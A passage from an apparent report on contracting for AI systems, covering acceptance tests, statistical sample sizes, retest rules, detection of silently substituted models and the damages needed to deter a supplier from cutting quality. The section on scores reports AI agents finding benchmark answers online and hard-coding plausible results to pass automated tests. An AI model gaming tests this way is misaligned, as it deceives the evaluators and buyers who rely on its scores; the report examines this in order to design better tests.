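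A contract could instead let people judge the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used human judges for 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The judges compared each AI agent's work with a professional's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell below professional standards.

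FrontierCode still relies on checklists, though very careful ones. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and decided in advance what would make them reject a change. The checklists also include requirements that the instructions leave out but a good programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. In a contract, the supplier could object that it never promised to meet these unstated requirements. The parties could avoid this dispute by having an independent expert write the criteria before the test and keep them sealed until the test is over.

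These standards would produce much lower figures than the sorting guarantee. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. A supplier that promised 95% on work of this difficulty would almost certainly owe damages.

Judges also disagree about whether good work is acceptable. METR asked maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without telling them who wrote each change. The maintainers accepted only 68%. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost all the AI work they saw was unacceptable. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the reported agreement is weak evidence of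 how the study's judges would treat borderline work.

A buyer can allow for strict judges by mixing human work into the test, as METR did. The agency could require that the judges accept the assistant's replies at least 90% as often as its caseworkers' replies. If they accepted 68% of the caseworkers' replies, they would need to accept 61% of the assistant's. The judges shouldn't know who wrote each reply, and neither party should choose them alone, since a lower score saves the agency money and a higher one saves the supplier money.

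Suppliers may prefer to promise a good process. Wiggin notes that service levels for AI often cover matters such as data quality and timely investigations instead of results. The agency can check such promises easily, but a supplier could investigate every complaint on time without improving the replies.

### What it would cost

The table compares three tests for a $2 million contract. The item counts and hourly rates are illustrative, but the figure of 40 hours per task comes from FrontierCode.

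| | Sorted letters | Finished work, with judges | Software, with criteria written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Work per item | Two clerks, one minute each | Three experts, one hour each | 40 hours to write the task and criteria |
| Hourly rate | $30 | $60 | $100 |
| Cost | $1,000 | $18,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of contract price | 0.05% | 0.9% | 10% |

The second test relies on the agency having past work by its own staff for comparison. If the agency had to commission new work at $632.60 an item, the average price of the Remote Labor Index projects, 100 items would add about $63,000. The test would still cost around 4% of the contract price. But on a $100,000 contract, the judges' fees alone would be 18% of the price.

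Judges have to read new work each time a test is repeated, so using them every three months would cost $216,000 over three years, slightly more than writing the software tasks once. The agency could reuse those tasks cheaply, but the supplier would learn more about them with every result. Several agencies that wanted similar software could share the cost of writing new tasks.

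## Acceptance tests and their errors

Marking 1,000 sorted letters costs the benefits agency about $1,000, so it can easily afford a test. But a different 1,000 letters would give a slightly different score, and the agency has to decide from one sample whether to take over a $2 million system. It could reject a system as good as the supplier promised, or accept one it should have rejected. Manufacturers face the same choice when they check a few components to decide whether to accept a batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk.

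### How many documents to test

The agency and the supplier first have to agree on how much of each risk to accept. Suppose they allow a 5% chance of failing a system that is really 95% accurate, and a 10% chance of passing one that is really 90% accurate. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of documents they need:

n = {[1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

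Here p₀ is the good system's error rate and p₁ is the bad one's. The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 10% risks. If p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 10%, the test needs 221 documents, and the system passes if it makes no more than 16 errors. The formula is an approximation, and a correction that NIST describes would add 20 documents.

| Accuracy levels to tell apart | Documents needed |
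|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 221 |
| 95% and 92.5% | 776 |
| 95% and 94% | 4,396 |
| 99% and 96% | 192 |
| 99% and 98% | 1,178 |

The last row is a problem for the agency because its guarantee also requires 99% accuracy on eviction appeals. These make up 1% of the mail, or about 830 letters a month, so even a whole month's appeals would be too few to distinguish 99% accuracy from 98%. The agency could collect appeals for six weeks, or accept a test that only detects systems with 96% accuracy or below.

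NIST uses the same 5% and 10% risks in an example about a factory line, but the agency should probably accept less, because a system at 90% would cost it $600,000 in corrections over three years. Cutting the chance of passing such a system from 10% to 1% requires testing on 447 documents, which adds only about $226 to the cost of marking.

A system at 92.5% would pass the 221-document test about half the time. The supplier would still owe performance damages for the missing points, which limits the harm from a wrong pass. But damages depend on the size of the shortfall, and a sample large enough for a pass-or-fail decision may be far too small to measure the shortfall accurately. If a system scores 92% on 221 documents, the margin of error is 3.6 points either way, or about $430,000 at $120,000 a point over the contract. Marking 10,000 documents would cost about $10,000 and reduce the margin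 to about half a point, or $64,000.

The supplier also benefits from the larger sample. If it owes damages for any score below 95% and its system is exactly 95% accurate, it will owe something about half the time, and it earns nothing when the system scores above 95%. Unlucky scores would cost the supplier $33,000 on average in a test of 1,000 documents and about $10,000 in a test of 10,000.

All these figures assume that each document is a separate piece of evidence. If a law firm sends the agency 50 near-identical letters, the system will probably sort all of them correctly or none. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the true margin of error was three times what the simple formula gave, so the test was only as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. The agency can avoid most of this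 problem by picking letters one at a time from the whole month's mail instead of testing a single day's. *evalci* (2026) describes a small software library that applies Miller's methods to a table of test results.

### Failures too rare to find

Suppose the agency tests 3,000 documents for a serious failure, such as sending a claimant's medical records to the wrong person, and finds none. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But if it processes 1,000,000 documents a year, a rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures.

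To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the agency would need to test about 3,000,000 documents without a failure. That is every document the system will sort during the contract, and marking them would cost more than the system.

Other industries set targets that nobody could confirm by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor might fail. Engineers can do this because they know how pumps and valves break, but nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates.

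The agency can test extra documents of a dangerous kind, as it does with eviction appeals, but only if it anticipates the danger. To guard against other severe harms, it has to limit what the system can do and have a clerk check the decisions that matter most. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic, so an average score is a poor guide to the worst ones.

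### Errors in the answer key

The clerks' marking mistakes make a pass-or-fail test less reliable too. Take a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a letter contains an appeal. If the answer key is wrong at random for a share ε of letters, a system with true accuracy a will score

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

The second term counts the cases where a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If the key is wrong 2% of the time, a system that is 95% accurate scores 93.2%, and a perfect system scores 98%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) derives this limit for tasks with any number of categories.

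On a test as small as 221 letters, with 16 errors allowed, the loss of 1.8 points raises the chance of failing a good system from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3. If the parties know how often the answer key is wrong, they can correct for it by testing whether the system scores 93.2% or 88.4%, but the test then needs 296 letters.

Many published tests have worse answer keys than this. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked 15 well-known benchmarks and found faults in about 5% of the questions in one widely used set of school mathematics problems. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Earlier researchers had also found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used.

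Real errors are seldom random, though. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a second labeller disagreed with the answer key on 3.5% of 1,065 items. Random errors at that rate would have lowered the tested model's score by about three points, but counting its answers as right when they matched either the key or the second labeller raised the score by only 1.1 points, to 88.0%. The model had learned from labels produced the same way as the key, so it probably shared some of the key's mistakes. A system that learns from the agency's past sorting could also repeat the clerks' errors and have them marked correct.

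The agency should therefore not use its old sorting records as the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies mistakes copied from older data as a common source of wrong answers in benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues offer a cheap way to find errors: give each question to several AI models and have a person check any that at least one model gets "wrong". This misses a mistake only if every model makes it too. The agency could use models from different developers and send the examiner any letter on which at least one model disagrees with the key.

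### Why retests need limits

Under McNair's sample clauses, a contractor can repeat a failed test twice before the buyer may reject the plant. If the agency copied this rule and used a fresh sample each time, a 90% accurate system with a 10% chance of passing any one test would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three (1 − 0.9³), and a 65% chance with ten attempts.

Plant buyers can be generous with retests because luck has little effect on the results. A urea plant that makes 1,850 tonnes on Monday will make about the same on Tuesday unless the contractor changes something. The contractor also has to modify the plant and usually pays for the feedstock in each retest. An AI supplier, by contrast, could repeat the agency's test for about $221 without improving the system.

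Banning retests would be unfair to the supplier, since a good system fails one test in 20 by chance. Requiring a modification first, as McNair does, has little effect if the supplier can reword one instruction and call it a modification. A better method is to set a pass mark that accounts for all three attempts. If the limit is 14 errors in 221 documents instead of 16, a 90% accurate system has about an 11% chance of passing at least one of three tests, and a 95% accurate system has a 0.3% chance of failing all three.

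The parties could instead add up the errors from every attempt and apply the original pass mark to the total. This also keeps the bad system's chance of passing at about 11%, but it is unfair to a supplier that has fixed its system, because the old errors still count. It would suit a retest of an unchanged system.

McNair's rule that an interrupted test starts again from the beginning also needs changing. A supplier that could watch its score might find a reason to stop a test that was going badly, so the agency should count any interruption the supplier causes as an attempt.

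### When the same test gives different results

A supplier can pass by luck even when the test documents stay the same, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's word choice didn't help, partly because small rounding differences in the computers can also change the answer.

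One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five. A supplier that could choose which run counted would choose the best, so the contract should specify that the result is either the first run or the average of several.

An average can also stay steady while individual results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 tasks. The overall score varied by only about one point in 100, but 16 of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. If the agency's system behaved this way, its bill for corrections would be predictable, but a claimant who sent the same letter twice might get two different results.

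Newer models don't seem to have solved this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their estimates of how likely they were to be right improved, but the consistency of their results across runs improved very little. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that unpredictably fails 10% of its tasks may still be useful to a person who checks its work, but not when it acts alone. The agency might reasonably accept a lower minimum where clerks review every result.

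Repeating a test is most useful when new tasks are expensive. Marking another letter costs the agency only $1, but the software test costs $200,000 for 50 tasks. If a system solves half of those tasks, the test's margin of error is 14 percentage points. If the tasks range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller's calculations imply that running each one four times would cut the margin to about 10 points. More runs could not cut it below eight, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

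### What a score can hide

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined both agents' scores and how the agents earned them. They built a shared system for testing agents and used it to run nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They used AI to search records of the agents' actions on four of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

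In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had written plausible results into their code to pass the automated tests. The scores also did not show how serious some errors were. Web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, and some agents booked flights with the wrong card. The models are now old, but a buyer that looks only at the final score would miss the same faults in a new one.

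The records can also help a supplier that fails an acceptance test. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. A plant contractor doesn't pay for failures the buyer caused, and an AI supplier could fairly ask for the same protection when the agency's records system goes down during a test.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer brought no gain in accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and surrounding software scored within two points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. The agency's guarantee already fixes the set-up, but the model can still change without the agency or the supplier knowing, because some providers have replaced one model with another under the same name without notice. The tester should therefore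 keep a few dozen of the test documents and run them again once the system is in service.

Passing an ordinary test may leave much unproved. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited 84 passes that agents had earned on professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's scoring software gave the same result again, whether the agent had actually worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether the result held over five runs. Of the 84 passes, 19 met all four conditions. The other 65 weren't necessarily wrong, because a pass also failed the audit if the researchers couldn't rerun the scoring.

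### Who holds the test documents

In McNair's clauses, the contractor runs the performance tests while the buyer and the lenders' representative watch and then evaluate the results. This works for a plant because the contractor gains nothing from seeing the meter early. An AI test has to stay secret, and it can leak even if no one means to cheat. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid to test one customer service agent when they found that the agent's published instructions included examples from the test, and they had to throw out the results.

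An independent tester, rather than the agency, should draw the sample of letters at random and keep it secret. The agency gains from a low score and could pick unusually difficult letters or have its clerks settle close calls against the supplier. The tester should mix the letters with the day's ordinary mail and record the system's answers before anyone sees the answer key.

After the test, the supplier needs to see the letters and the key so that it can challenge the marking and fix its own errors. Those letters can't then be used for a retest, so the tester has to draw new ones. Replacing software tasks costs much more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that can generate variations of a task, for example by renaming the fields in a database. Such variations would cost much less than new tasks, although a supplier that had seen the originals would still have some advantage.

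The agency has no lender that would pay for a second opinion on the test results, so the agency and the supplier should name the tester in the contract. They should split the tester's fee, which should be the same whether the system passes or fails.

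## Paying for quality after acceptance

A urea plant keeps performing much as it did in its test, but the model inside the benefits agency's sorting system could change overnight, and the system would still return a category for every document.

The agency therefore learns less from its acceptance test than the buyer of a plant does. It can use the contract to restrict changes and can repeat the test, but a supplier that profits from cutting quality may look for ways around both. The agency also has to keep enough of the supplier's money at risk to make cutting quality unprofitable.

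### Models that change under the same name

Developers announce some changes, though not always far ahead. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported on 10 September that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would retire its V4 Pro model four days later and send every request for it to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Customers who had tested their software on V4 Pro would get answers from a different model without changing their code. Flash cost about a third as much for output and less than a quarter as much for input, so a supplier paid a fixed price would have kept a large saving. DeepSeek said Flash did better on the company's own tests, but those tests don't measure how well it sorts one agency's letters.

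Companies that run other developers' models sometimes alter them without telling anyone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, which Meta publishes for anyone to run. They had each service and Meta's own version continue the same passages several times. Because any model's answers vary, they tested whether a service's answers differed from Meta's more than Meta's differed from each other. By this test, 11 of the 31 services were running something different from Meta's version. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model, did.

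Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes of this kind. One of them was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose services passed every test. A difference doesn't prove fraud, or even worse answers. Companies often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. On a set of coding problems, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy.

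Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three services that sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer them. Of the 24 models checked, 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A reputable supplier would avoid such resellers, but the agency can't see where its supplier buys the model, so the contract should require the supplier to buy from the developer or an authorised cloud service.

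Even the right model may reason less than the customer paid for. Many models let the customer choose how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning costs more. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, sent each problem to a reseller twice in random order, once at the level they had paid for and once at a lower level. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the paid-level answer would win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. Six of the seven commercial resellers they audited failed, on at least one model, to show that they delivered the paid level. Some gave less reasoning than ordered, and others gave more, which can increase the bill.

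### What an outsider can detect

Checking which model a service is running has become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models 250 times to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. Models differ in which options they tend to pick, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. For the four models they examined most closely, the check was right more than 99.5% of the time when the service replaced the whole model. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of up to 96 cents to record the genuine model's choices. The check can also estimate what share of requests a service sends to a declared backup model. Its main weakness is that a change in settings can raise a false alarm.

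A company that wants to hide a change can make it much harder to find. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, and the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A test like that of Gao and colleagues also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

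More reliable methods require the company's help. Changes to a model are much easier to detect from the probabilities it assigns to each word than from its text, but some developers don't reveal these probabilities, and the buyer needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Some newer chips can certify which model produced an answer, but the company running the model has to choose to offer this. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, certification slowed the service by less than 3%.

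The agency is buying correctly sorted letters, and it can measure those without knowing which model sorted them. Compressing a model often makes little difference to its performance. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before compression and 77.8% afterwards. If the letters are sorted just as well, the agency has lost nothing, although it might still worry about errors too rare for testing to find.

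Identity checks are more useful as an early warning. An independent tester could run one every night for a few cents and repeat the accuracy test when the model's fingerprint changes. The check needs only a record of the model's behaviour on the day of acceptance, because the same methods can compare a service with its earlier behaviour. The contract would have to give the tester direct access to the model, since the sorting system returns only categories.

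### Versions, notice and repeat tests

The agency's guarantee already fixes the model version, instructions, staffing and spending limit. The version entry should also state any compression and the reasoning level, because someone could change either without changing the model's name.

Keeping one version for all three years would be hard and probably unwise. Developers withdraw old models, and even in their buyers' toolkit, Bridge and colleagues ask for only 12 months of use and 90 days' notice. Newer models are also often better and usually cheaper. The contract therefore needs a procedure for changing versions, in which the supplier gives notice, runs both versions on the same fresh letters, and switches only if the new one passes the acceptance test. Testing 221 letters costs $221, which is too little to justify delaying a useful change.

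DeepSeek's customers would have had no time for this procedure in September. The agency could guard against a sudden withdrawal by requiring the supplier to keep ready a second model that has already passed. If the supplier has none, the agency's clerks will have to sort the mail, and the supplier should pay for their time because it chose the model.

Notice doesn't help with a change that the supplier hides or doesn't know about, so the agency should also repeat the test regularly. Testing 221 letters a month would cost about $8,000 over the contract, or 0.4% of the price. Because the letters come from the whole month's mail, the supplier can't pass by improving the service for a single day.

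Repeated testing puts an honest supplier at risk, though. A system that is really 95% accurate fails one test in 20 by chance, so it has an 84% chance of failing at least one of 36 monthly tests. Under the toolkit's rule of two misses in a row, only about 8% of good systems would wrongly fail, but a supplier could also perform badly every other month without failing.

### How much money has to be at stake

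Suppose the system reaches 95% accuracy because the supplier's staff check the 10% of documents with the lowest confidence scores. Checking 100,000 documents a year, at a minute each and $30 an hour, costs $50,000. If the staff stop checking after acceptance, accuracy falls to 90%. The agency sees only the results, and the supplier can blame a bad month on luck. Economists call this moral hazard, a seller's incentive to cut quality when the buyer can't observe the seller's work.

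Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, studied a similar problem. A hospital pays a firm to train software that sorts patients, but can't see whether the firm bought enough carefully prepared training data. It can only measure the software's accuracy on examples it kept back and pay according to the result. They worked out the smallest payment that makes it worthwhile for the firm to buy enough of that data.

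The simplest case has only two levels of service. Good service costs the supplier c_H and passes the test with probability P_H. Poor service costs c_L and passes with probability P_L. The supplier earns an extra sum S, the stake, if it passes. It therefore expects to make S × P_H − c_H from good service and S × P_L − c_L from poor service. Good service is at least as profitable when

S ≥ (c_H − c_L) / (P_H − P_L)

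The stake, S, must be at least what the supplier saves by providing poor service, divided by the difference between the probabilities that good and poor service pass. A fixed fee doesn't affect this minimum because the supplier receives it either way. For the same reason, the incentive is the same whether the agency pays S as a bonus or claims it as damages.

Suppose good service succeeds on 90% of tasks, poor service succeeds on 70%, and poor service saves the supplier 1 per task. If the buyer judges a single task, it has to put 1 / (0.9 − 0.7), or 5, at stake. If it judges ten tasks separately, it has to put 50 at stake in total.

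Judging the ten together is much cheaper. The buyer should pay only for results that are more likely to come from good service than from poor service. Eight successes are slightly more likely from poor service (23% against 19%), but nine are more likely from good service, so the pass mark is nine. Good service reaches it 73.6% of the time and poor service 14.9%, a difference of 0.587. Poor service now saves the supplier 10, so the stake is 10 / 0.587, or about 17.

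| Tasks judged together | Pass mark | Good service passes | Poor service passes | Stake needed | Stake per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 82 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 101 | 1.01 |

Saig and colleagues proved that, in this two-level case, no other payment rule deters poor service with a smaller stake. The rule is the same as the Neyman–Pearson test, the standard statistical method for deciding between two explanations of the data. The stake falls to the saving if the two levels of service never produce the same results, but no stake is large enough if they always do.

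An honest supplier will dislike the ten-task version because it goes unpaid about 26% of the time. The supplier loses 4.5 on average and will want to add that to its price. With 100 tasks, it goes unpaid in only about one in 200 contracts.

The same calculation gives the minimum stake for the agency's own contract. Its 221-letter test passes a good system 95% of the time and one at 90% accuracy 10% of the time. If the agency ran the test once a year, on letters from the whole year, the supplier would need to have $50,000 / 0.85, or about $59,000, at stake each year. With 50 letters and a limit of three errors, the pass rates would be 76% and 25%, and the stake would have to be $98,000. Marking another 171 letters for $171 reduces the amount the supplier has to risk by $39,000.

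Performance damages of $40,000 a point would cost a supplier at 90% about $200,000 a year, four times what it saved by no longer using the checkers. The agency therefore doesn't need to pay a separate bonus, provided it keeps testing and the contract lets it collect the damages. Damages per point can require a larger maximum payment than damages for missing a single pass mark, but they are easier to defend in court because they follow the agency's actual loss.

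Damages per point also do less harm if the agency sets the guaranteed level too high. In experiments with software that reads handwritten digits, Saig and colleagues found that slightly underestimating the achievable accuracy cost the buyer little. When the buyer slightly overestimated it, the firm training the software had so little chance of earning the payment that it used the smallest training set it could. If the agency paid a bonus only at 99% accuracy and the best available system reached 96%, the supplier might settle for 90%. If the supplier instead owed damages for each point below 99%, it would still gain from each improvement.

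Real suppliers have more than two options, and the best rule can then be more complicated. In the same experiments, though, a simple pass mark was the best rule more than 85% of the time.

### When the buyer can leave at any time

These calculations assume that the buyer and supplier know how many tasks they will judge. Many AI services have no fixed end, because the customer can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, showed that two sensible ways of paying can then reward poor service.

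One is to pay for each success, as Intercom's customers do. Suppose the buyer has one hard problem and stops once the service solves it. The supplier collects a single fee whichever model it uses, so it will use the one that reaches a solution most cheaply. Velasevic and colleagues illustrate this with two older Claude models on a set of programming tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
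|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 61% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $27.03 | $8.05 |
| Average attempts until a success | 1.64 | 2 |
| Average cost of a success | $44.31 | $16.10 |

The supplier makes about $28 more with the weaker model, and a higher fee doesn't help because it raises the income from both models equally. The cheaper model is more profitable whenever the ratio of the costs (here 3.36) is greater than the ratio of the success rates (1.22). If the buyer had committed to a fixed number of attempts, a fee of about $173 per success would have made the better model worthwhile. This figure comes from the stake formula, which divides the $18.98 saving by the 11-point difference in success rates.

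The weaker model may be an acceptable result for this buyer, who waits for two attempts on average instead of 1.64. The difference may hardly matter if failed attempts are harmless, but it matters much more if an expert needs an hour to find each failure.

The other method is to pay only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this rule costs the buyer the least on average. In the ten-task example, the stake would have to be about 31, but a seller providing good service would earn it only 35% of the time. The average payment would be 10.9, compared with 12.5 under the pass mark of nine.

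The rule fails completely if the buyer leaves after the first failure. Every contract then ends with a failure, so the supplier never earns anything. Providing good service only means doing more unpaid work, an average of ten tasks instead of about three. A supplier that expects this will choose the cheaper service.

An anytime contract avoids both problems by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1 and measures how much more likely the results so far are under poor service than under good service. In the example, a success multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and a failure multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3. The supplier earns the stake if the score is 1 or less when the buyer leaves, so it needs five successes to make up for one failure.

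If the buyer leaves after the first failure, the supplier still gets the stake if at least five tasks succeeded first. The chance of this is 59% with good service and 17% with poor service. If the buyer leaves after the first success, the supplier gets the stake only if the first task succeeds, and the chance of this is 90% with good service and 70% with poor service. The score distinguishes good service from poor in both cases, so a large enough stake will deter poor service.

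Velasevic and colleagues proved that this rule needs the smallest possible stake when the supplier doesn't know how the buyer will decide to leave. To set the stake, the parties apply the formula to every possible way of leaving and take the highest result. If the buyer can leave at any point within ten tasks, and poor service costs the supplier nothing, the stake rises from 17 to about 19. In this example, an honest supplier does worst when the buyer leaves after five tasks with one failure, when one more success would have earned the supplier its money.

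### A betting audit that protects an honest supplier

Under the anytime contract, an honest supplier can still often lose the stake. If the buyer leaves after the first failure, good service goes unpaid 41% of the time. Velasevic and colleagues therefore also describe a more lenient audit, which works like a bet against the supplier.

An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on failure before each task, at odds that are fair if the supplier keeps its promise. If the guaranteed success rate is s₀ and the result s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each task changes the gambler's money E as follows:

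new E = old E × [1 + λ(s₀ − s)]

The number λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler may change between tasks but must choose before seeing the next result. A supplier that keeps its promise gives the gambler no advantage, so E doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever passes $20 is at most 5%. The agency could withhold the stake only if E is above $20 when the contract ends. A supplier that kept its promise would then have at most a 5% chance of losing the stake, no matter when the agency left the contract or how often it checked the results.

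A guarantee of 90% and a λ of 2.22 reproduce the score from the anytime contract. The agency can run the audit without knowing how bad the supplier's cheaper service would be, but it must estimate this to set the stake.

This protection requires a much larger stake over a short contract. With a limit of $20, a supplier would need only six successes in ten tasks to pass. Good service would almost always pass, but poor service would pass 85% of the time, so the stake would have to rise from 17 to 67. Over 100 tasks, the pass mark would be 80 and the stake about 102, barely more than without the protection. The audit therefore suits a system that handles a million documents a year much better than one that handles a few large projects.

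Under the agency's 95% guarantee, each error would double the gambler's money and each correct letter would reduce it by about 5%. With monthly testing, the chance of wrongly failing a good system at some point in the contract would then be at most 5%, instead of 84%. If a system were 90% accurate from the start, the gambler's money would exceed the $20 limit after about 160 letters on average, usually in the first month or two.

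A supplier could abuse a running score by behaving well at first. After a year of honest service, the gambler would have almost no money left, so if the supplier then sent its checkers home, the agency would need about ten more months of tests before the score passed $20. Velasevic and colleagues analyse a supplier that chooses between two policies for the whole contract, so the agency has to deal with a mid-contract change separately.

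It could restart the score every quarter and raise the limit to $240. The chance of finding against an honest supplier would be at most 1 in 240 each quarter, so the total over 12 quarters would still be at most 5%. A system at 90% would exceed the higher limit about 280 letters after a restart, which falls in the second month of the quarter.

### What the theory leaves out

The stake formula depends on the supplier's costs, which the supplier has an incentive to understate. The agency could estimate them from published model prices and the wages of the people who check documents. If it erred on the high side when estimating the saving, the stake would be larger, but an honest supplier would risk little as long as the test is accurate.

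A contract designed to deter one kind of poor service may not deter another. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to make a supplier use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also deterred using every other Claude model on the same leaderboard. But in an artificial example, their contract didn't reliably deter services that were both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against. So the agency should check its stake against several shortcuts, such as a cheaper model, less reasoning or fewer human checks.

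The theory also assumes that the buyer can dictate the payment rule. A small agency usually can't, since AI suppliers write most of the terms. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) examines a supplier that offers the customer a menu of services, each with payments that depend on the result. The supplier may still want to put its own money at risk, because otherwise the customer has no reason to believe that the expensive option is better. The paper finds that this need for trust sets a minimum price for each option, below which the supplier would earn more by secretly delivering something cheaper.

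Finally, the model covers a single contract, so like Holmström and Milgrom's it leaves out renewals. A supplier that expects to earn $60,000 a year in profit for two more years would lose $120,000 if the agency left. That amount counts towards the stake only if the agency could realistically replace the system, and it shrinks as the contract nears its end.

### When a cap is too low to deter

A cap on damages limits the supplier's stake in quality, so it can be too low even when it exceeds what the supplier saves by cutting quality. Suppose the contract caps the agency's damages at $55,000 a year, and the supplier saves $50,000 by sending its checkers home. Under the yearly test, poor service fails only 85 percentage points more often than good service, so cutting quality costs the supplier at most $46,750 in damages on average and leaves it at least $3,250 ahead.

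Raising the damages rate wouldn't help, because the supplier would still pay no more than $55,000. The agency could mark more letters, which would bring the required stake closer to $50,000. With a cap below $50,000, even a perfect test would leave the supplier better off providing poor service, unless it feared losing the contract.

A cap on the total for all three years can fail in a different way. If the cap is $400,000 and the supplier owes $200,000 a year for a system at 90%, the supplier reaches the cap after two years. In the third year, it can spend less on checkers without owing any more damages. The agency could terminate the contract, but with only a year left it might decide to put up with the errors.

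## Setting damages, caps and security for an AI system

A cap on damages can be high enough to discourage a supplier from cutting quality and still leave the agency with a large part of its loss. To find out how much, the agency has to work out what each point of accuracy below the warranted level costs it over the life of the contract.

### The rate and the cap

Each percentage point of accuracy below the warranted 95% costs the agency $40,000 a year in corrections. Over three years, at a discount rate of 5%, that comes to about $108,930, using the same formula as for the urea plant's shortfall in output. If the system sorts only 92% correctly, the vendor therefore owes about $326,790.

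A plant contractor usually pays such a sum once, but the agency would do better to charge $40,000 a point each year, based on that year's tests. With a single payment, a supplier that had already paid for three missing points would gain nothing by fixing them, and the agency would have no further claim if accuracy fell to 91%. The agency can still use the present value to compare the possible damages with the price.

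Applied to the agency's $2 million contract, the usual caps in a plant contract would be:

| Liability | Usual cap | Most the supplier could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Delay damages | 20% of price | $400,000 |
| Performance damages | 20% of price | $400,000 |
| Both together | 30% of price | $600,000 |
| Everything | 100% of price | $2 million |

The cap on performance damages doesn't reach as far as the minimum level:

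| Accuracy | Agency's loss | Supplier pays | Agency bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | $108,930 | $108,930 | $0 |
| 92% | $326,790 | $326,790 | $0 |
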